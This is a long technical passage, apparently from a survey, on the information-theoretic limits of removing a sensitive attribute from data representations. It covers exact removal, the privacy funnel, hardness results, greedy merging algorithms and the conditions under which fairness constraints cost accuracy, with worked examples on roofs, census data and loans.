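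The set of points that representations can reach is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. To reach a point on the line between Z₀ and Z₁, g uses a biased coin to choose which of the two to release for each photo, and releases the coin's result with it. Since the coin is independent of Y and A, the information about Y is a weighted average of its values for Z₀ and Z₁, and so is the information about A. The result of the toss must be released because mixing can otherwise destroy information. For example, if Z₀ is the correct roof label and Z₁ is the opposite label, each holds 1 bit about the roof, but a mixture that uses a secret fair coin holds none.

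Every point on the line from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.278) is therefore achievable, but some representations leak less than the line for the same amount of information about the roof. Suppose that g labels only 30% of the photos in each country ambiguous instead of 60%, again taking them from the tiled roofs of Country 1 and the untiled roofs of Country 0, and labels the rest correctly. Z then holds 0.7 bits about the roof. It now depends on the country, because "tiled" appears on 50% of Country 1's photos and 20% of Country 0's. The leak is 0.096 bits, compared with 0.139 bits on the line. With 50% of photos ambiguous, the leak is only 0.015 bits and Z holds 0.5 bits about the roof, which recovers a sixth of the roof information that exact removal destroyed.

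### A test for wasteful representations

Because every point on the line is reachable, any representation on the wrong side of it is suboptimal, which means that another one has the same leak and more information about the target, or the same information and a smaller leak. Zhao, Dan and colleagues turn this into a test. Z is suboptimal if

I(A;Z) / I(A;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (Δ·H(A)) > 1.

The first fraction compares the leak with the smallest leak that allows perfect prediction. The second compares the remaining uncertainty about the target with the smallest uncertainty that exact removal allows. If g outputs the roof label but flips it at random in 10% of photos, the leak is 0.173 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the fractions sum to 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40. A mixture on the line with the same leak would hold 0.77 bits of information about the roof, compared with 0.53 for the noisy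 label.

The test works in only one direction. A sum below 1 does not prove that a representation is optimal, because the frontier can lie beyond the line.

Using the test also requires estimating the information quantities. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that when Z has a limited number of possible values, a sum clearly above 1 in a sample gives a reliable result, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The features inside a neural network are harder to handle, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids optimising mutual information directly because it is difficult to estimate from finite samples. Researchers often use the log-loss of a trained classifier in place of the conditional entropy, but it tends to be too high. Using it therefore understates the leak, which makes the test too lenient, and overstates H(Y|Z), which makes the test too strict.

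### Numerical targets

For numerical variables and squared error, the share of the target's variance that Z explains replaces I(Y;Z) as the measure of retained information. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that if Y and A have correlation ρ and Z explains none of the variance of A, then Z explains at most a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of Y. With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 64%.

The limit follows from splitting Y into its best linear prediction from A and a remainder R, which is uncorrelated with A and has a share 1 − ρ² of Y's variance. Let W be the best prediction of Y from Z. If Z is useless for predicting A, then W is uncorrelated with A, so its covariance with Y equals its covariance with R. Because W is a best prediction of Y, this covariance also equals the variance of W. It is at most the product of the standard deviations of W and R, so the variance of W is at most the variance of R.

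This condition is weaker than exact removal because it requires only that the average of A be the same for every value of Z. The limit therefore also holds under exact removal, but exact removal can lose more information about the target. Coding the roofs and countries as 0 and 1 gives a correlation of 0.6 and a limit of 64% of the target's variance. The three-valued representation explains 40%.

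Both conditions lead to the same limit when Y and A are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The remainder R is then fully independent of A, so g can release R itself. Again, g needs access to A to subtract its effect. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if g has access only to Y in this Gaussian case, and Y and A are correlated, any representation independent of A is also independent of Y. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that their limit is reachable when the features computed from X are Gaussian, and conjecture that it is also reachable in broader settings.

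They also derive the whole frontier for regression. If Z may explain a share α of the variance of A, with α at most ρ², the largest share of the variance of Y that it can explain is

(|ρ|·√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))².

For ρ = 0.6, the limit is 64% at α = 0, 73% at α = 1%, 90% at α = 10% and 100% at α = 36%.

In the Gaussian case, Y, A and a single-number Z can be pictured as directions in space, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Y and A are about 53° apart. A Z at right angles to A is 37° from Y, so its squared correlation with Y is 0.64. Turning Z from there towards Y raises its squared correlation with Y immediately, but raises its squared correlation with A only very slowly at first. Removing the last small part of the attribute therefore loses the most information about Y relative to the amount removed, as it did in the roofs example.

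### Results on two datasets

In 2022 Zhao, Dan and colleagues compared four representations with these limits on two datasets. In the Adult census data, the target was income and the attribute was gender. In 1,823 records of law students, the target was undergraduate grade average and the attribute was gender, coded as a number. The representations were the single score from a logistic or ordinary linear regression, a set of linear features, the hidden features of a neural network, and the hidden features of the same network with adversarial training.

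| Representation | Adult: bits about income | Adult: leak in bits | Law: grade variance explained | Law: gender variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Linear features | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Adversarial network | 0.202 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

On the Adult data, the most information about income that can survive exact removal is, in theory, 0.628 bits, and the smallest possible leak at full utility is 0.037 bits. The adversarial network retains less than a third of that maximum and still leaks almost twice that minimum. All four representations fail the test, and Zhao, Dan and colleagues conclude that all of them are strictly suboptimal. Both networks are better than the two simple representations on both measures. Adversarial training loses 0.014 bits of information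 about income and reduces the leak by 0.024 bits.

On the law school data, the ceiling on explained variance in grades is 0.040, and the smallest share of gender variance that can be explained at full utility is 0.007. None of the four methods beats another on both measures. Gender and grades are only weakly correlated (ρ² is about 3%, based on the published figures), so removing gender needs to reduce the explained variance in grades by only about 0.001. The best network explains 0.022 with gender still present, so removal accounts for very little of its distance from the ceiling.

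### How much of the gap is noise?

These ceilings assume that the inputs determine the target. A census record does not determine a person's income, and no network in the Adult experiment of the previous section had an error rate below 15.7%. For a yes/no target, the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, measured in bits, is at least twice the error rate of the best classifier. A representation with 0.628 bits of information about income would therefore allow a classifier with an error rate below 9%. Unless much better classifiers exist for these records, no method could come near that ceiling, even if it had no attribute to remove.

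The test has the same problem. All four representations leak more than 0.037 bits, so using the true income label as the representation would beat each of them on both measures. But g cannot compute that label from the record, so doing worse than an encoder that is given everyone's income is not evidence of a fault in the methods.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues anticipate the objection in two footnotes. They write that noise complicates the analysis without fundamentally changing it, and that removal adds a loss of Δ·H(A) to the loss from noise. They prove a version with noise for regression, in which the best predictions of Y and A from X replace Y and A themselves. For classification, the claim about Δ·H(A) is too strong. Suppose the photos are so blurred that they show the country but not the roof. The best log-loss from such a photo is 0.722 bits, and after exact removal it is 1 bit. Removal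 therefore adds 0.278 bits, which is less than the 0.6 bits given by Δ·H(A).

The general bound still holds with noise and is the right one for calculating the extra loss. On the Adult data, it implies that exact removal loses at least 0.037 bits, whereas Δ·H(A) is about 0.18. If the plain network's 0.216 bits were all the information about income in the records, the ceiling for a leak of 0.068 bits would be 0.216 − 0.037 + 0.068 = 0.247 bits. The adversarial network would then be 0.045 bits below the ceiling, not 0.426. The true ceiling may be higher, because a better network might extract more than 0.216 bits.

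*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) deals with the noise by estimating two frontiers, using networks trained at many settings. The label-space frontier is what an encoder could reach if it saw Y and A directly, and the data-space frontier is what it can reach from X. No removal method can reach the points between the two without more informative data. In one test on face photos from the FairFace dataset, the target was sex and the attribute was race. At a parity violation of about 3%, the label-space estimate was 100% accuracy and the data-space estimate was 94.4%. On celebrity photos, with high cheekbones as the target, and on census data, with employment as the target, the two frontiers for demographic parity were up to about 20 percentage points of accuracy apart.

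Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that these frontiers are estimates and aren't guaranteed to be optimal. On FairFace, a few publicly available models did better than the data-space estimate for one fairness measure. The researchers attribute this to the models' larger training sets. But these models still compute their features from the photos, so the true data-space frontier must be higher than the estimate.

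*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) describes a linear program that computes the most information about Y that can survive exact removal, without any training, when X has a manageable number of possible values and its joint distribution with Y and A is known. This works whether or not X determines Y and A. Some information survives whenever shifting probability between inputs can change the distribution of Y without changing that of A. No such shift exists for the blurred photos, because any shift that changes the distribution of roofs also changes that of countries.

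Zhong and colleagues add a cap on I(X;Z), the information the representation carries about the input, as when storage or bandwidth is limited. Above a critical rate, the cap makes no difference. In the roof example, this rate is 0.722 bits, of which only 0.4 help someone who doesn't know the country. Below the critical rate, the linear program no longer applies, so they give an iterative algorithm that keeps the leak at zero. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, it converges to a solution that no small adjustment improves to first order, though not necessarily to the best solution overall.

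## How much must leak when the data should stay useful for any task?

The limits so far assume that the owner of the data knows the target. Often the owner doesn't. Someone who posts a photo cannot list everything that friends might look for in it, and a statistics office does not know what researchers will ask of its records. The owner can then try to keep Z informative about the whole input. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, stated this as an optimisation problem and named it the privacy funnel:

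minimise I(A;Z) over all g, subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

R is the number of bits about the input that the owner insists on keeping, and PF(R) is the smallest leak that any g can achieve at that R.

Suppose photos come in four equally common types: a street with tiled roofs, a garden with a tiled roof, a garden with an untiled roof and a street with untiled roofs. Country 1 accounts for 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of these types, respectively. X is the type, so it has 2 bits of entropy and carries 0.280 bits of information about the country. Unlike the full photos in the earlier sections, the type does not determine the country.

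### From an adversary's costs to bits

The funnel grew out of a threat model in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). The person who receives Z for a legitimate purpose is also the adversary. He knows how A and X are distributed and how g works, and he has unlimited computing power. Before seeing Z, he assigns a probability to each value of A to minimise some expected cost, and he revises those probabilities after seeing Z. The privacy loss is the resulting fall in his expected cost.

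The definition works with any loss function, and Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz use log-loss. The adversary's lowest expected loss is then H(A) before he sees Z and H(A|Z) afterwards, so his gain is exactly the leak, I(A;Z). One of their reasons for choosing log-loss is that, for an attribute with three or more values, it is the only smooth loss function that depends solely on the probability given to the true value and that an adversary minimises by stating his honest beliefs.

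They measured usefulness differently, by capping the average distortion between X and Z. For example, someone who wants film recommendations but doesn't want the recipient to guess her politics could limit how many of her ratings g may change. Average distortion is a weighted sum of the probabilities that define g, and the leak is a convex function of them, so standard software can find the g that leaks least under the cap. Makhdoumi and colleagues used log-loss to measure distortion as well as the leak. The distortion is then the recipient's log-loss in reconstructing X, which averages H(X|Z), and capping it is the same as requiring I(X;Z) ≥ R. This spares the owner from deciding which changes to the data matter, but the problem is no longer convex.

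The funnel uses the average leak over all values of Z, which can hide rare but severe leaks. For example, a representation that reveals the country in 1% of photos and is blank for the rest leaks only 0.01 bits on average. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz therefore also define maximum leakage, the fall in the adversary's uncertainty from the single most revealing output, which is 1 bit in this case. They also show that differential privacy, a common standard that limits how much one person's record can change an output, does not in general bound either kind of leakage, because it does not account for correlations in the data.

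### Adversaries who care about something else

An adversary may not care about log-loss. He may only want to name the right country, or to guess a location with the smallest error in kilometres. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that a small leak limits him as well, as long as his cost is bounded. If the cost never exceeds L in absolute value, then

gain ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(A;Z),

with the leak in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

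To prove this, let q₀ be the adversary's best belief before he sees Z, and q_z his best belief after he sees the value z. His gain from z is the average of C(A, q₀) − C(A, q_z), where C is the cost and A follows its distribution given z. If A followed its overall distribution instead, this average could not be positive, because q₀ would be the best belief. The gain is therefore at most the difference between the two averages. Since C(A, q₀) − C(A, q_z) lies between −2L and 2L, the averages differ by at most 4L times the total variation distance between the two distributions of A. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The average of D over all values of Z is the leak, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the adversary's average gain is at most 4L times the square root of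 half the leak.

Suppose an adversary's loss is 1 for naming the wrong country and 0 for naming the right one. Subtracting ½ from both losses does not change his gain but halves L, so the bound becomes √2 · √I(A;Z). With a leak of 0.015 bits, his accuracy can rise by at most 14 percentage points. If he instead wants to minimise his error in kilometres, which can reach about 20,000 on the Earth's surface, the bound for the same leak guarantees only that his average error falls by less than about 2,900 km.

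Because of the square root, a leak that looks negligible in bits may still matter. A label that matches the country in 51% of photos, when guessing gives 50%, leaks about 0.0003 bits. The bound allows a gain of 2 percentage points for this leak and the true gain is 1, so the square root is not an artefact of the proof. To guarantee a gain of at most one point, the owner would have to keep the leak below about 0.00007 bits. For leaks above 0.18 bits, the bound does not limit the accuracy of guesses between two equally common countries.

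Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for a single release, because its usual justification involves many independent samples and it only bounds the quantities people care about, such as the chance of a correct guess. They replace it with two related measures that are also easier to estimate from samples. Arimoto's mutual information captures the chance of a correct guess exactly, and f-information does the same for squared error. For measuring usefulness, Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, cite a result that supports log-loss. In yes/no classification, minimising log-loss also minimises an upper bound on any smooth, convex loss that rewards honest probabilities. But they add that a complete justification for using mutual information as a loss function in learning is still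 missing.

### The floor and the ceiling

The previous section's general bound, with the whole input as the target, also gives a floor on the leak. By the chain rule, the information that Z holds about the input has two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(A;Z) + I(X;Z|A).

The last term cannot exceed H(X|A), so any g that keeps R bits has

I(A;Z) ≥ R − H(X|A).

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) note in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that a representation Z reaches the floor only if Z and A together determine X.

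Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, pair this lower bound with an upper bound on PF(R) of R · I(A;X)/H(X). The owner can always achieve the upper bound by releasing the input unaltered with probability R/H(X) and a blank otherwise. They also show that PF(R)/R never falls as R grows, so the leakage per bit released about the input is lowest when few bits are released.

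Two of their examples show that neither bound can be improved in general. In the first, X consists of A and some unrelated data W, as in a table where the sex column has no relation to the other columns. The owner can drop A and release W, so the leak is zero up to R = H(W) and then follows the floor. In the second, A determines X, as when the attribute to hide is a home address and the data is the country it lies in. Every bit about the country is also a bit about the address, so the leak equals R for any g.

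For the four photo types, H(X|A) is 1.720 bits, so the floor is zero up to R = 1.720. At R = 1.5 the upper bound is 0.210 bits, which leaves a wide gap. The example below shows that the minimum leakage at R = 1.5 is close to zero but above it.

### When can anything be released without a leak?

Calmon and colleagues show that, for data with finitely many values, a representation can hold some information about X and none about A if and only if some score f(x) varies with the input but has the same average in every group.

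If such a score exists, the owner can shift it so that its average in every group is zero, then release the result of a coin flip that lands heads with probability ½ + εf(x), with ε small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. The coin lands heads half of the time in every group, so the result is independent of A, but it still depends on X. Conversely, suppose Z is independent of A but not of X. Then for some value z, the probability of releasing z varies with the input, but its average in every group equals the overall frequency of z. This probability is therefore a score of the required kind.

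An equivalent condition is that the probability vectors P(A|X = x), one for each input x, are linearly dependent. (Asoodeh and Calmon state the theorem with "independent", but the consequences they draw from it hold only for dependent vectors.) Vectors are always dependent when there are more of them than dimensions, so something can be released without a leak whenever the input has more possible values than the attribute. Photos easily meet this condition. If the input is only "tiled" or "untiled", any score that varies has different averages in the two countries, so nothing can be released without a leak, as in the earlier sections. For the four types, a score of 1 for streets and −1 for gardens works, because half of each country's photos show streets.

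When the condition fails, Calmon and colleagues measure how nearly it holds by finding the score whose variance the attribute explains least. If X has no more values than A, that smallest share is the smallest "principal inertia component" of X and A. It is zero exactly when a release without a leak exists. When it is above zero, the lowest achievable ratio of leaked bits to disclosed bits is at most this share. For the roof label alone, the share is 0.36.

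If the owner releases n independent samples together, the share falls to its nth power, an effect Calmon and colleagues compare to hiding a needle in a haystack. Suppose each photo comes from an independently drawn country. The label of a single roof holds 1 bit and leaks 0.278 bits about the country. If Z reveals only whether two photos show the same kind of roof, it still holds 1 bit about the roofs but leaks only 0.096 bits about the pair of countries. If Z reveals only whether the number of tiled roofs among ten photos is odd or even, it leaks less than 0.0001 bits, but few people would have a use for that information.

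The condition guarantees only that some information can pass. Calmon and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much, but warn that it can be far below the true maximum when the input can take many values. Rassouli and Gündüz's linear program computes that maximum if the whole input is used as the target. According to *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), later researchers extended this approach to allow small leaks.

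### The information bottleneck turned upside down

The funnel's name alludes to the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. If A is the variable of interest, the bottleneck maximizes I(A;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) below a cap, whereas the funnel minimizes I(A;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) above a minimum.

Asoodeh and Calmon plot the bottleneck and the funnel on one diagram, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(A;Z) on the vertical axis. The points that representations can reach form a convex region, with the bottleneck as its upper edge and the funnel as its lower edge. For the four photo types, the label "tiled" or "untiled" and the label "street" or "garden" each hold exactly 1 bit about the input, but the first leaks 0.189 bits about the country and the second leaks nothing.

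The two problems differ in more than sign. Processing independent samples together can reduce the leak in the funnel, as with the pairs of roofs, but it doesn't help in the bottleneck. Asoodeh and Calmon also prove that the best bottleneck representation never needs more values than X has, but the best funnel representation sometimes does.

### Why the best representation is hard to find

In a convex minimisation problem, a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a poor solution. One requirement for convexity is that any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. The funnel does not meet this requirement. If R is 1 bit, the correct roof label and the opposite label are both permitted, but their blend, the secret coin toss from the previous section, is not. The curve PF(R) is still convex, because the owner can release the result of the toss, but it is difficult to find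 a g that lies on the curve.

Tishby and colleagues' method for the bottleneck repeatedly adjusts g until it reaches a stationary point, where small changes to g have no first-order effect. This point may be a minimum or a maximum. Makhdoumi and colleagues considered adapting the method but found no guarantee that it would converge to either.

Bruno and Vaccaro showed in October 2026 that computing PF(R) is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every input distribution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. From any network they construct variables X and A and a value of R. If the network contains such a group, the smallest leak equals the floor R − H(X|A), and otherwise it is slightly higher. A fast method for computing the smallest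 leak would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

The result also rules out fast approximation algorithms with an error of at most 1/(4n²) bits, where n is the number of possible inputs. With a thousand possible inputs, that is 0.00000025 bits, which is far more precise than protecting a photo requires. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether a fast algorithm can guarantee an error of order 1/n, or at least a constant error. They call finding efficient algorithms with proven accuracy perhaps the most important open problem.

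### Merging values step by step

Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a simple greedy algorithm. It starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges two values of Z, so that g no longer distinguishes them. At each step it considers every pair and, among the merges that leave at least R bits of information about the input, makes the one that reduces the leak most. It stops when no permitted merge remains.

Suppose the owner of the four-type photos sets R = 1. Merging any two types removes 0.5 bits, leaving 1.5. The leak starts at 0.280 bits, and how much it falls depends greatly on which two types are merged first.

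| Types merged | Share from Country 1 after merging | Leak left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiled street, untiled street | 50% | 0.015 |
| Tiled street, untiled garden | 65% | 0.173 |
| Tiled garden, untiled street | 35% | 0.173 |
| Tiled street, tiled garden | 75% | 0.234 |
| Untiled garden, untiled street | 25% | 0.234 |
| Tiled garden, untiled garden | 50% | 0.266 |

The algorithm first merges the two street types, which reveal the most and point to different countries. An adversary who sees the result guesses the country correctly 55% of the time, down from 75% with the original types. That is 5 points better than chance, well below the 14 points that the square-root bound allows. The second step merges the two garden types, which reduces the leak to zero and leaves 1 bit of information. Merging a garden type with the streets instead would have left only 0.811 bits, less than R.

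Makhdoumi and colleagues point out that the algorithm need not find the best solution. It never splits a type between two values of Z, and in this example splitting does better. Take 100 photos of each type and release three values:

- 75 tiled streets and 75 untiled streets
- 100 untiled gardens and 25 tiled streets
- 100 tiled gardens and 25 untiled streets

Half of the photos mapped to each value of Z come from Country 1, so the leak is still zero, but Z now holds 1.174 bits about the type. Solving the linear program confirms that this is the maximum. With R = 1.1, the merging algorithm would have stopped after its first step and unnecessarily leaked 0.015 bits.

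### The census experiment

Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 1994 US census data. The released attributes X were age (seven bands), gender, and education (four levels), which gives 56 combinations. The sensitive attribute A was the pair of age and whether income was above or below $50,000.

Makhdoumi and colleagues ran the merging algorithm for a range of values of R to trace the smallest leak it could find. They then ran a reversed version, which merges values to keep the leak large, as a bottleneck would. The two curves enclose a range of leaks for each amount of information kept. A data owner who chooses g carelessly could end up anywhere in that range. The researchers take the distance between the curves as a rough indication of how much careful design can reduce the leak. Since neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the optimum, the true range may be wider.

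Age belongs to both X and A in this experiment, so anything Z reveals about age counts fully as a leak. To keep the leak low, g has to blur age and rely on gender and education. That suits a recipient who wants to study schooling but not one who wants to study ageing. The experiment measured only information and did not test any task on the released data.

### Inputs too varied for a table

The merging algorithm needs a table of how often each input occurs with each value of the attribute. Nobody can write such a table for photos, although Asoodeh and Calmon use a shared image with a sensitive location as their example of the funnel. A neural network can learn g from samples instead, but training it requires estimates of I(X;Z) and I(A;Z). Asoodeh and Calmon review the evidence that popular neural estimators of mutual information are unreliable. Their variance can grow exponentially with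 the true value, and their estimates can violate the data processing inequality. The variance problem is worst for I(X;Z), which is large by design, and overestimating I(X;Z) would make g look more useful than it is.

For continuous data, exact answers exist mainly in simple cases. Asoodeh and Calmon solve one in which X and A are single numbers that are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, and g may only add Gaussian noise to X. With ρ = 0.6, the full input leaks 0.322 bits about A. A noisy version that keeps 2 bits about X leaks 0.297 bits, and one that keeps 1 bit leaks 0.227 bits. A version that keeps only a small fraction of a bit leaks about ρ², or 36%, of that amount, and any finite amount of noise leaves some leakage. Adding noise blurs everything about X equally, so a more selective g can do better when parts of the input have nothing to do with A.

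### What a good funnel score guarantees for a task

After both merges, the representation Z of the four types has an excellent funnel score because it keeps half of the information about the input and leaks nothing. A recipient can use Z to tell streets from gardens without error, but not to tell whether a roof is tiled. Half of the street photos and half of the garden photos show tiled roofs, so Z holds no information about the roof and the recipient can only guess.

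The funnel weights all bits about the input equally, so it first removes those most closely related to the attribute. A target that depends on the attribute is made up of those bits. Even the better three-valued representation keeps 1.174 bits about the input but only 0.174 bits about the roof, which allows 69% accuracy.

A weak guarantee holds for every target. The information about Y that g destroys is I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z), which equals I(X;Y|Z) and is therefore at most H(X|Z). If a representation keeps R bits of information about X, it loses at most H(X) − R bits about any target. After the first merge, this limit is 0.5 bits, and the representation loses exactly that much about the roof target. A real photo might have millions of bits of entropy, and g could keep all but one of them and still destroy the answer to a particular yes/no question.

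Suppose the owner insists that no target whatsoever may lose more than t bits. The whole input is one possible target, so Z must keep at least H(X) − t bits about it. The floor then gives

I(A;Z) ≥ I(A;X) − t.

If data should stay useful for any task, almost everything it reveals about the sensitive attribute must leak, because inferring the attribute is itself one of the tasks. Suppose a full photo determines which of two equally common countries it comes from, so it carries 1 bit about the country. A representation that loses at most 0.1 bits of the information relevant to any task then leaks at least 0.9 bits about the country.

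The owner therefore has to say which tasks matter. The textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version of the funnel that replaces I(X;Z) with I(Y;Z), the information Z carries about a chosen label Y. If the label for the four photo types is the roof, the street-or-garden representation has zero usefulness, and identifying every roof leaks at least 0.189 bits.

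## When does removing a correlated attribute cost no accuracy?

Removing an attribute that is correlated with the target does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender knows only which of two equally large groups each applicant belongs to. In group 0, 60% of applicants repay their loans, and in group 1, 90% do. The group is correlated with repayment (Δ = 0.3), but repayment is more likely than default in both groups, so the most accurate classifier predicts repayment for everybody and is right 75% of the time. Hiding the group changes neither the best prediction nor its accuracy.

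Hiding the group does lose information. A lender who knows the group can predict a repayment probability of 60% for one group and 90% for the other, with an average log-loss of 0.720 bits. Without the group, the lender must predict 75% for everyone, and the log-loss rises to 0.811 bits. The increase of 0.091 bits is I(A;Y), the mutual information between group and repayment.

Now suppose that only 40% of group 0 repays. The most accurate classifier predicts default for group 0 and repayment for group 1, and is again right 75% of the time. Without knowing the group, the lender sees an overall repayment rate of 65%, predicts repayment for everyone and is right 65% of the time. Accuracy falls by 10 points because the best prediction now differs between the groups.

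### What correlation guarantees

If A adds nothing about Y once X is known, exact removal raises the lowest achievable log-loss by at least I(A;Y), so removing a correlated attribute always increases log-loss. For a single target, removal does not lower the best achievable accuracy if and only if at least one of the most accurate classifiers on X already satisfies demographic parity, because exact removal and demographic parity have the same lowest error.

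Such a classifier can still give different applicants different answers. Suppose that half of each group has a strong credit history and half a weak one. Applicants with strong histories repay 80% of the time in group 0 and 95% in group 1, and those with weak histories repay 30% and 45% of the time. The overall repayment rates differ, at 55% and 70%, but in both groups the most accurate classifier predicts repayment for strong histories and default for weak ones. A lender who releases only "strong" or "weak" therefore reveals nothing about an applicant's group and keeps the full 75% accuracy. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) proves an approximate version, in which the loss of accuracy is small if accuracy and the fairness constraint favour the same decision for nearly all inputs.

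How much removal harms decisions also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When one kind is worse than the other, the best classifier predicts "yes" when the probability is above some threshold other than ½, as Menon and Williamson note. In the first example, a lender who needs at least an 80% chance of repayment lends only to group 1. Without knowing the group, the lender estimates a 75% chance for every applicant, so they lend to nobody and lose all the profitable loans.

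If the base rates differ, removal reduces accuracy at one or more thresholds. Suppose instead that the best classifier satisfied parity at every threshold. The probability of a "yes" would then have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. But a group's average probability of a "yes" is its base rate, so the base rates would be equal.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a data distribution "ideal" if the best classifier is exactly fair however mistakes are weighted. They derive exact conditions for a distribution to be ideal when there is a single normally distributed feature and fairness means finding the same share of the true "yes" cases in each group. One condition is that the groups have equal base rates. Their method searches for the ideal distribution nearest to the real one and shifts the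 data or a language model's internal features towards it. They report that this reduced bias in predicting occupations from short biographies without significantly affecting accuracy.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

Accuracy against the records can differ from accuracy against the truth. Suppose 60% of job candidates in each of two groups of equal size are qualified, and their applications show who is. Past managers marked every qualified candidate in group 1 as suitable, but only a third of the qualified candidates in group 0. The base rates in the records are therefore 60% for group 1 and 20% for group 0.

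| Classifier | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 90% | 70% |
| Most accurate on the records under exact removal | 80% | 100% |

The first classifier rejects everyone in group 0, because even a qualified candidate in that group has only a one-in-three chance of a positive record. The second must select both groups at the same rate, and it makes the fewest errors on the records by selecting exactly the qualified candidates. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar result by Blum and Stangl. In a simplified model and under certain conditions, the most accurate fair classifier on biased data is also the most accurate classifier on the unbiased data. Sharma and Deshpande later extended this result beyond the simplified model.

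Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation, since real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels. They used synthetic data and COMPAS, a set of criminal records from a Florida county. They treated the COMPAS labels for reoffending within two years as the truth and added bias to a copy. They then compared ordinary classifiers with three that aimed for equal selection rates, using F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases the classifier finds. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary ones on the biased labels, but they scored better on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias.

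These results depend on the "we're all equal" assumption, which is that the true labels are independent of the attribute. The paper acknowledges that the argument can look circular, and replies that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness alone could not have produced the higher scores. The original COMPAS labels do not satisfy the assumption, so the main test used a subset that does. On COMPAS data that violated it, fairness at first lowered the score even on the unbiased labels, and helped only once the added label bias was large. This is expected from the error floor, which also applies to the true labels, with Δ as the gap between the groups' true base rates.

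More recent work confirms that label bias matters but does not settle how often it makes removal beneficial. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative harmed fairness considerably more than having few members of the group in the data. In particular, the models correctly identified a smaller share of the group's positive cases. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method that explicitly models the suspected labelling bias. On celebrity photos, where annotators disagree about features such as a slightly open mouth, the method improved F1 on cleaned labels and moved the difference between groups towards the level in the cleaned data. Exact removal would push that difference to zero even if the true difference is not zero.

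Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument in which the labels are correct but the inputs are noisier for one group. In their example, half of the exam candidates in each group are qualified, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. Qualified candidates average 4 in both groups. Unqualified candidates average 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified candidates less well in group 0. The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0, which miss 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified candidates respectively. Lowering group 0's cutoff to 2 equalises the miss rates but raises that group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

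If unqualified candidates in group 0 also averaged 0, the cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate for them too. Dutta and colleagues prove that in their setting there are always ideal distributions like this, on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. They argue that researchers should measure accuracy on these distributions instead of on the biased data. But they also note that the ideal distributions are not unique, and a proof that they exist does not show that any of them describes the real candidates. The example is also of little use for understanding correlated attributes, because half of each group is qualified, so A and Y are independent and the conflict comes entirely from the noise.

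### When the correlation does not last

A correlation in the training data may be absent when the classifier is used. Suppose the photos show the country clearly but the roof is blurred, so that it looks like the right type only 70% of the time. In the training photos, as before, 80% of Country 1's roofs and 20% of Country 0's are tiled. The most accurate classifier on these photos ignores how the roof looks and answers "tiled" for every photo from Country 1 and "not tiled" for every photo from Country 0. It is right 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time on new photos in which half of the roofs in each country are tiled.

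The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity on the training photos relies mostly on how the roof looks. Roofs that look tiled are still more common in Country 1, so the classifier also reverses 12 of every 100 answers in each country. It is right on 60% of the training photos and 66% of the new ones. Removing the country lowers accuracy by 20 points on the training photos and raises it by 16 points on the new ones.

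A classifier that uses only the roof's appearance would do better still, with 70% accuracy on the new photos. The parity classifier corrects for a difference that no longer exists, so it labels 40% of Country 1's new roofs and 60% of Country 0's as tiled.

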